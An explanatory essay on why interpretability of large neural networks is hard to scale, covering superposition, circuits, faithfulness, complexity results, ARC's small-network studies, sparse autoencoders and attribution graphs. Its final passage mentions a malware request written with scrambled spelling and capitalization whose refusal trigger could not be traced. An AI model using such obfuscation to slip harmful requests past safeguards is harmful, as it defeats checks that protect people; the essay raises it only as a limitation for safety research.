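# Explaining large neural networks with other computers: why interpretability is hard to scale, and who explains the explainer

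## What it means to explain a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers did the early work mostly by hand, one component at a time. The largest networks now contain trillions of adjustable numbers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls manual inspection impractical at current sizes.

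If a network is too big for people to analyse, a computer might be able to do it instead. Atkinson (2024) takes this idea seriously in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*. The numbers inside a network fully specify its behaviour, and neural networks can learn to approximate almost any function, so one could try to train a second network to turn the first network's numbers into an interpretation. The objection is that the second network is as opaque as the first, so its output seems to need an explanation too, and so on without end. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as an explanation, and it helps to look at what happens inside a network before deciding that.

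### From input to output

A network turns input numbers into output numbers using neurons, small units that designers arrange in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Activations change with the input, while the weights, a term that usually covers the biases too, stay fixed once training ends.

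Take a network with one input x, two neurons A and B, one output, and all biases at zero:

- A = ReLU(1 × x)
- B = ReLU(−1 × x)
- output = 1 × A + 1 × B

For x = 3, A is 3, B is 0 and the output is 3. For x = −3, A is 0, B is 3 and the output is again 3. A person can see from these four weights that A passes positive numbers through, B flips the sign of negative ones, and the network computes the absolute value of x. Some language models can now do this too. Willison (2026) describes work by Takehi and colleagues in which frontier models interpreted and modified a model's raw weights, supplied as text.

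Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a larger design, the transformer. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the list for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. After that, a block of neurons much like A and B, only thousands of them, transforms the list at each position separately. In outline:

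new list = old list + attention output + neuron-block output

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. To write a longer text, it picks a token, appends it and runs again.

### Weights, explanations and interpretations

Anyone can download the weights of some very large transformers. Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers and 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion of which are used to process any one token. With enough hardware, a person can use the weights to calculate the model's next-token probabilities for any prompt, but the weights come with no description of what each part of the model does, such as "this computes the absolute value".

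Besides being long, a list of weights is only one of many that compute the same function. Swapping neurons A and B along with their weights changes the list but not the function. As Atkinson points out, every attempt to learn directly from weights runs into this symmetry, and a layer of just ten neurons already has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Rescaling has the same effect. With input weights of 2 and −4 and output weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the small network still computes the absolute value. An analyst wants a description that stays the same under changes like these.

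*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that a list of a network's weights can help explain its output. Its main case is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by tissue density. The classification of an image can be deduced from every weight and connection, the numbers for that image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. This meets one standard philosophical account of scientific explanation, which requires a deduction from law-like premises and observed facts. Complexity does not make a network less explainable, because a longer deduction is still a deduction. It does make the explanation harder to understand, and understanding depends partly on the reader.

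Erasmus and colleagues describe interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get a more understandable one. One of their examples is a network that computes the absolute-value function. Working through the weights for a particular x explains the output. "The network returns |x|" is an interpretation that matches the network on every input. "The network returns x" is simpler but true only for positive inputs, so they call it a local interpretation. Other interpretations replace the network with a simpler function that approximates it, with some error.

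Philosophers who take a more pragmatic view object that an explanation has to suit its audience, so a derivation nobody can follow does not qualify. Erasmus and colleagues answer that people can have an explanation before they understand it, as students often do, but cannot understand something they are unable to explain. The dispute is partly about terminology, since machine-learning researchers tend to reserve "explanation" for the understandable product, and in that sense the weights are raw material. Distinguishing between having an explanation and understanding it is still useful, because it shows that errors enter when the weights are condensed into something people can follow. The weights are complete, but any shorter account omits something, even if only the mechanism, and may also describe something that is not in the network.

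### Neurons, features and superposition

Neurons often stand for more than one thing, which makes it hard to explain a larger network by writing a short description of each neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

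They therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, which is a pattern across many neurons in fixed proportions. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively prefer to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour that goes with it.

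The leading explanation for why neurons are polysemantic is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, a network with two neurons might have to store three features: city names, dates and programming code. It could store them like this:

| The text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a city name | 1 | 0 |
| a date | 0 | 1 |
| programming code | 1 | 1 |
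| a city name and a date | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 now responds to city names and to code, which have nothing to do with each other. A researcher who watches neuron 1 alone cannot tell which of the two is present. The next layer can, since it receives both neurons:

- city name = ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2)
- date = ReLU(neuron 2 − neuron 1)
- code = ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

Each formula gives 1 when only its own feature is present and 0 when only one of the others is. The scheme fails in the last row of the table, where a city name and a date together are indistinguishable from code.

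Whether sharing neurons helps depends on how rare the features are. If each feature turns up independently in one text out of a hundred, a city name and a date appear together in one out of ten thousand. A network that used its two neurons only for cities and dates would miss code in one text out of a hundred. If all mistakes count the same, sharing does a hundred times less harm here.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn arrangements of this kind. They trained a network to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, spread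 out like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it could not filter out the interference between features.

In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a wide layer can represent a great many features that interfere with each other only slightly. Superposition is the hypothesis that large language models store features this way. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, so finding them does not prove superposition. Much of the automated work is still based on the hypothesis, including sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

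### Circuits and interventions

We can know what a network represents without knowing how it uses that information. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the absolute-value network, the path from the input through B to the output is the circuit for negative numbers. A well-studied example in transformers is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module) together continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

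Researchers test claims about circuits and features with interventions, which change a network's internals to see whether its behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. If B handles negative numbers, then forcing B to zero should leave the output for 3 unchanged and turn the output for −3 into 0, and it does. This is called ablation. Patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input, and steering adds a feature's direction to the activations to push the output one way. Barez and colleagues treat interventions as what separates causal evidence from correlation, but caution that a successful one can identify a real pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

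### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing and predict every output correctly, yet be wrong about how the network computes them. For example, squaring the input and then taking the square root gives the same outputs as the little network, but no part of the network squares anything. Ablating B exposes the mistake because the network then fails only on negative inputs, which the squaring explanation doesn't predict.

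An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's logic, and they warn that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI. They also describe "faithful" as true to the model's behaviour, which is a weaker standard. The squaring story meets only the weaker standard. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to know what the network will output, but not for someone who wants to repair the network or needs to know how it would behave after an internal change.

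Some older language networks had an attention module that gave each position in a sentence a score, and people took the scores as a measure of how much each word mattered. Madsen and colleagues point out that the scores apply to intermediate results, each of which may already combine information from several words. A high score at one position therefore need not mean that the word there was important.

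A description of when a neuron activates can also be accurate but leave out the neuron's function. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in the smaller GPT-2, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. That description would be accurate whether the neuron's function was to signal that the next word starts with a capital letter or to count sentences.

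### Subject model, explainer and checker

Automated analysis involves three roles. The subject model is the trained network that researchers want to explain. The explainer is the program or model that produces the explanation. The checker tests the explanation, and can be a person, an ordinary program, an experiment or another model. In the OpenAI project, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used the first two terms in much this sense. Their checker was another language model, the simulator, which predicted a neuron's activations from the written description.

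If the subject model is the absolute-value network, the explainer might be a language model that reads the four weights and outputs "absolute value, with B handling the negative inputs". The checker could be a few lines of code that run the network on a range of inputs, then set B to zero and run it on the same inputs again. That code would catch a wrong answer about B however the explainer reached it. A simulator is harder to trust as a checker because it is itself a large network that nobody fully understands.

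## Why analysis by hand fails as networks grow

A person can work out how the absolute-value network works in a minute or two, because it has only two neurons and four weights. Analysis by hand fails on a language model, most obviously because there is too much to look at. But "size" refers to several quantities, which grow at different rates and cause different problems.

### What grows

Doubling the width of every layer doubles the number of neurons but roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has about 1.5 billion weights and 307,200 neurons. Researchers usually start with neurons because there are fewer of them and a single weight means very little on its own.

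Researchers can't tell from a model's design how many features it has. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model can have many more features than neurons. Nobody knows the true number for any large language model, so researchers choose how many to look for. In 2024, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

Features also act together. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many features make about a hundred times as many pairs. A circuit can involve far more than two features.

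The table below is an illustration. It assumes that a person spends ten minutes on each item and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Items to inspect | Number | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 51,200 hours, or 26 years |
| Weights in GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 125,000 years |
| Features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary | 34 million | 2,800 years |
| Pairs of those features | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 48 billion years |

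A hundred people could label the neurons in about three months, although OpenAI had GPT-4 do it instead. No team could inspect every pair of features. Most pairs probably never interact and wouldn't need inspecting, but someone still has to find the ones that do.

The number of possible inputs grows fastest of all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Any test of an explanation covers a tiny sample of these, and the model could behave differently on the rest. People can't even read everything a model trained on. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculated that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

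### Two studies from 2023

These numbers measure how much there is to inspect, but not whether each part becomes harder to understand. The parts could become easier to understand, because a network with more neurons has less need to share them between features, so each neuron might come to represent just one.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image-recognition networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network (a unit here is roughly what a neuron is in a language model). Crowd workers saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

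When the example images were real photographs, workers scored about 80 per cent on every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The newest designs did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet, an almost ten-year-old network. Size and extra training data had not made individual units easier to interpret.

Even the 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the ones that excited the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, and scores fell sharply. With computer-generated examples in place of photographs, scores fell almost to chance. Workers could recognise what excited a unit most but had little idea how it usually behaved. The test also relied on each feature matching a single unit, so it would have missed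 any that were spread across several. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

In the same year, a team at Google DeepMind tried to trace a circuit by hand in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Earlier work of this kind had used much smaller models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions because only the large model could answer them in the usual format. It picked the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights did about as well as guessing. The team studied only how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right answer to the letter A, B, C or D, not how it finds the right answer.

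Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 neuron blocks. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter, and found that 32 heads and 13 neuron blocks accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. Patching the activations of these 45 components from one question into a run on another with a different correct letter recovered most of the model's performance on the first question. The researchers also understood part of the mechanism fairly well. Some heads collect information from the text of the correct option. Others, which the team named "correct letter" heads, use that information to attend to the matching letter and make that letter more likely.

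It was harder to say what information the correct letter heads use. The team guessed that it was something like "the Nth item in a list", and tested this by varying the questions. Changing the punctuation made no real difference. When the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P, the team's simplified account of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, so the information seems to be partly general and partly specific to A, B, C and D. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The team also had no good explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions mattered much less when patched individually.

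The methods for locating important components worked on a model hundreds of times larger than before, but the description of what those components do held up only partly. Lieberum and colleagues called the work very labour-intensive and recommended automating it. Chinchilla is now old, and all nine vision networks were small even for 2023, so neither study is good evidence about current systems. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

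### How hard it is to find a circuit

There are about 10¹¹¹ ways to choose 45 of Chinchilla's 5,200 components. That is too many to try one by one when searching for a circuit, but a good algorithm might avoid nearly all of them. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, can help determine whether such an algorithm exists. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies it to networks made of plain layers of neurons, which transformers also contain.

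A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. In the absolute-value network, neuron A is sufficient for the input 3, but a circuit that works for every input needs both A and B.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a certain size for one particular input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is probably harder, since even checking a proposed circuit would mean ruling out a mismatch on every input. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or we accept a circuit close to the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also found similar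 barriers to identifying the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and the smallest set that a researcher could patch to produce a given output.

An easier version of the problem is to find a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is known to be essential. A program can do this by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons present just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last one removed is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may include many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method from 2023 also removes components one by one. They think this helps explain why the circuits it finds often contain unnecessary parts and stop matching the model on new inputs.

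These worst-case results rule out an efficient algorithm that works on every possible network. Trained networks are a small and unusual fraction of those, so an algorithm might do well on them even if it fails on others. The satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet software solves many practical cases of it. Several of the one-input circuit problems can be translated into satisfiability problems, so the same software might help.

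Adolfi and colleagues say that their results "should not paralyze" attempts to interpret networks. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't match the model. That evidence isn't decisive, since the methods could be causing these failures rather than the networks.

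### Compression and structure

Even after a program has found the right components, a person still has to understand them. Sarkar argues that this gets harder as networks grow because an explanation is a form of compression. Too much information confuses people, so explanations have to stay about the same length and leave out more of a larger network. A 100,000-word book would contain one word for every 15,000 weights in GPT-2 XL, but only one for every 28 million in Kimi K3.

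Sarkar concludes that explainability may never catch up with model complexity, but doesn't find this very alarming. People explain their actions to each other well enough without knowing what their neurons are doing, and many everyday uses of AI don't need an explanation at all.

The argument's weak point is that the number of weights may be a poor measure of how much there is to explain. A network with a thousand neurons could also compute absolute value, and "it returns |x|" would describe its outputs as completely as it does for the two-neuron network. How much there is to explain depends on how much regularity the larger network contains.

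Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a reason to expect a lot of structure in trained networks. Training data come from a world with patterns, and a network that does well on new data must have learned some of them, because memorising the examples would not be enough. Where there is a pattern, there is a shorter description. For example, one equation and a starting position give the location of an idealised pendulum at every later moment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that without it, trying to understand networks through their internal mechanisms is hopeless.

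This argument is better support for the claim that a short description exists than for the claim that anyone could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously more enlightening, and that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Language models also have to store many separate facts, and no general rule gives the capital of every country. The correct letter heads in Chinchilla seem to fall somewhere between general rules and memorised answers, with a feature that is partly a general idea and partly specific to four letters.

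Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has a related hope that depends less on human readers. ARC wants algorithms to find the explanations and use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. The plan also requires that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

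### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC has tried to explain some very small networks completely, with limited success. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC defines an explanation unusually strictly, as a calculation that starts from the weights and estimates how often the network is right. Running the network on thousands of random lists would also give its accuracy, but would not explain it. As a practical standard, ARC asks that the calculation be at least as accurate as such sampling for the same amount of computing.

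ARC has a harder standard for full understanding, measured in bits. Every check that could have gone either way, such as whether a weight is positive, adds a bit. Any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy also adds to the total. The total should not exceed the bits of selection that training needed to arrive at the network. This limit rules out a huge list of separate checks as an explanation.

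The network with 10 weights meets both standards. It takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. Its possible inputs form a plane, which the ReLUs divide into six wedges. Within each wedge, the network in effect multiplies each number by a positive constant and compares the results. In four of the wedges, the constants only have to differ in the right direction. The other two contain the cases where the numbers are nearly equal. There the constants should be equal, and they are to within about one part in 2,000. A little geometry shows that this mismatch makes the network wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The checks add up to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is a plausible match for the work that training did.

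The number of wedges grows exponentially as lists get longer, so this method soon becomes useless. For a network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and believes it more or less understands the result. ARC has not managed to explain the next network it studied in depth, which has 16 neurons and 432 weights, takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

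The researchers did learn a good deal about the network, which takes the numbers one at a time and updates its neurons after each. One neuron holds approximately the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. After the numbers 3 and 5, they hold about 3 and 2. If the next number is 2, they change to about 5 and 0. Three more neurons build on this pair, and two of those track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to design by hand a network that is right 99 per cent of the time.

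But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are much harder to untangle, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to parts of its own design. Small errors in its approximations also added up. ARC knew a good way to do the task and some of how the network does it, but could not calculate the 95.3 per cent from the weights.

ARC offered this network as a public challenge, and others have made some progress. Martin Keane sorted its neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases, and found that the comparators behave differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Keane reported that there was more left to understand. A partial account like this may be good enough for some purposes, such as fixing a particular mistake, but it doesn't meet ARC's standard.

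ARC has done better with much larger, untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The networks in the main experiment had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. In some cases the algorithm matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

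The algorithm works because the activations in a wide random network roughly follow a bell curve, so it only has to track small departures from that curve. Training can make other, more specific departures important, and the algorithm cannot identify which ones. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), lists trained networks as a key unsolved problem and suggests that a solution will probably need information about how training went as well as the final weights.

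## Splitting a large network into parts by machine

Researchers often train a second network to find the structure that ARC's algorithm misses. The best-known network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons have the activations (1, 0) for a city name, (0, 1) for a date and (1, 1) for programming code. A researcher who doesn't know this can record the activations on many texts and train a sparse autoencoder on the recordings. The autoencoder handles each pair of activations in two steps:

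- The encoder multiplies the activations by weights, adds biases and applies a ReLU. The result is one number per feature, the feature's activation. The dictionary has more features than there are neurons, in this case three.
- The decoder holds a direction for each feature, which is a list with one number per neuron. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results (plus a bias, which is zero here). The sum is a reconstruction of the original activations.

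With the three formulas given earlier, the encoder turns (1, 1) into 0 for city names, 0 for dates and 1 for code. If the direction for code is (1, 1), the decoder returns (1, 1).

The researcher doesn't specify the features in advance. Training finds them by adjusting the encoder and decoder to make a certain quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this one:

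loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

x is the list of activations and x̂ is the reconstruction, so ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. In the sparsity term, fᵢ is the activation of feature i, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its direction, and Σ adds up the products of the two for all features. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Without ‖dᵢ‖, the autoencoder could shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the loss without making anything sparser.

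With λ = 0.1, three possible descriptions of (1, 1) compare like this:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Sparsity term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| City name and date | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Code | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Two of the descriptions are perfectly accurate, and the sparsity term favours the one with a single feature. But the autoencoder would also label a text that contains both a city name and a date as code, because the activations are the same. The reconstruction error would be zero, so the loss would not reveal the mistake.

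The sparsity term also distorts the activations slightly. In this example, the loss is lowest when the code feature's activation is about 0.965 instead of 1, because lowering it that far reduces the sparsity term by more than it increases the error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by dropping the term and keeping only the k largest feature activations for each token, with k fixed in advance.

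A low loss is not the real goal, because a dictionary can achieve it without having any useful structure. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for every possible list of activations.

### From one layer to a trillion weights

In 2023, Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders could find understandable features in a transformer with a single layer, but it was unclear whether they would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, applying them to the running list of numbers for each token at the middle layer. Besides the dictionary of 34 million features mentioned earlier, they trained two smaller ones, with about 1 million and 4 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average.

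One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers forced this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Most features did not simply duplicate a single neuron. In a sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

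The dictionaries were far from complete. Their reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million features in use. In the smallest dictionary, 2 per cent were dead.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reduced the share of dead features. Their autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features, of which 7 per cent were dead, and was trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. To measure how much the autoencoder missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with its reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing budget.

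The same autoencoder looks much better on an older measure, where it scores 98.2 per cent. This measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues also found that larger subject models need larger dictionaries for the same accuracy, and benefit less from each increase in dictionary size.

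Both of these projects looked at one point in the subject model, but *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. Each layer has separate autoencoders for the attention output, the neuron block's output and the running list, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features. According to an automated summary of the announcement by Endigest, a news digest, the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion weights, more than ten times as many as all the Gemma 3 models have together.

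McDougall and colleagues found that reconstructions of the running list consistently hurt the model's predictions more than reconstructions of the other two. This is unsurprising, since the list carries everything that later layers receive. They also note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. In a post about the release, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

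Goodfire, an interpretability company, has worked on the largest subject models so far. It trained two sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, and later one on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a recording of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, took up 33 terabytes. Ten machines with eight processors each can make this recording in about six hours, while a simpler method would need close to a week. Goodfire used the resulting features to steer the model's reasoning, but gave no dictionary size and no figure for the performance lost, so we don't know how much of the model the method captures.

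### Transcoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one point in a model, but not how the model computes them from earlier features. A transcoder is a similar network that takes the input to a neuron block and predicts the block's output, again using only a few active features. Researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the running list at one layer and contributes to the outputs of the neuron blocks at that layer and all later ones. They replaced every neuron block with these features to build a replacement model, which keeps the original attention modules but otherwise consists of features that people can try to label.

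The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The team had left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the team trained 30 million features on about 16 billion tokens. An average of 235 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model.

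Training a cross-layer transcoder takes much more computing time for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features, for a model with 2 billion weights, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and that one with 5 million features, for a model with 9 billion weights, would take 3,844 hours. One reason is that each feature needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to, so with the same number of features per layer, doubling the layers roughly quadruples the transcoder's weights. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

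A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the team built a corrected version for each prompt. They ran the original model, measured the difference between each neuron block's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and added that difference back as an error term. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between positions, at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

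### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the corrected version arrives at one token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each connection between two features has a strength:

strength = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the strength of the connection is 1.5. The strengths of all the connections into a feature add up to its total input. This works because the attention patterns are fixed and the transcoder has replaced the neurons, so there is no other non-linear step between features.

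Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain. People then examine the features, label them and group similar ones by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised this or could first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both a two-step method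 and a shortcut.

The researchers tested this by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model produced other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model produced "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

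Ameisen and colleagues used the graphs to study how the same model adds 36 and 59. One set of paths estimates the approximate size of the answer, another works out the last digit from 6 and 9, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, the answer changed to 98. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. The division into two paths is well supported, but the finer details are less certain.

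These examples are some of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. Anthropic said in its announcement of the research that each circuit took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words. Modern models can reason for thousands of words, and the company suggested that people might need help from AI to understand the graphs for reasoning that long.

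Fixing the attention patterns causes many of the failures. When asked in a multiple-choice question what year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that activates after the letter B when B is the correct option. It did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct or why it attended to that option. Lieberum and colleagues had studied by hand how Chinchilla attends to the correct option, so in this respect the automated method showed less than the manual one.

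*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Both are much smaller than the largest models that researchers have analysed with sparse autoencoders.

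### Missing, split and unstable features

The error terms in a graph represent what the transcoder failed to capture. They feed into other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably failed because the text was so unlike its training data. This is a serious limitation for safety work, which often concerns unusual inputs.

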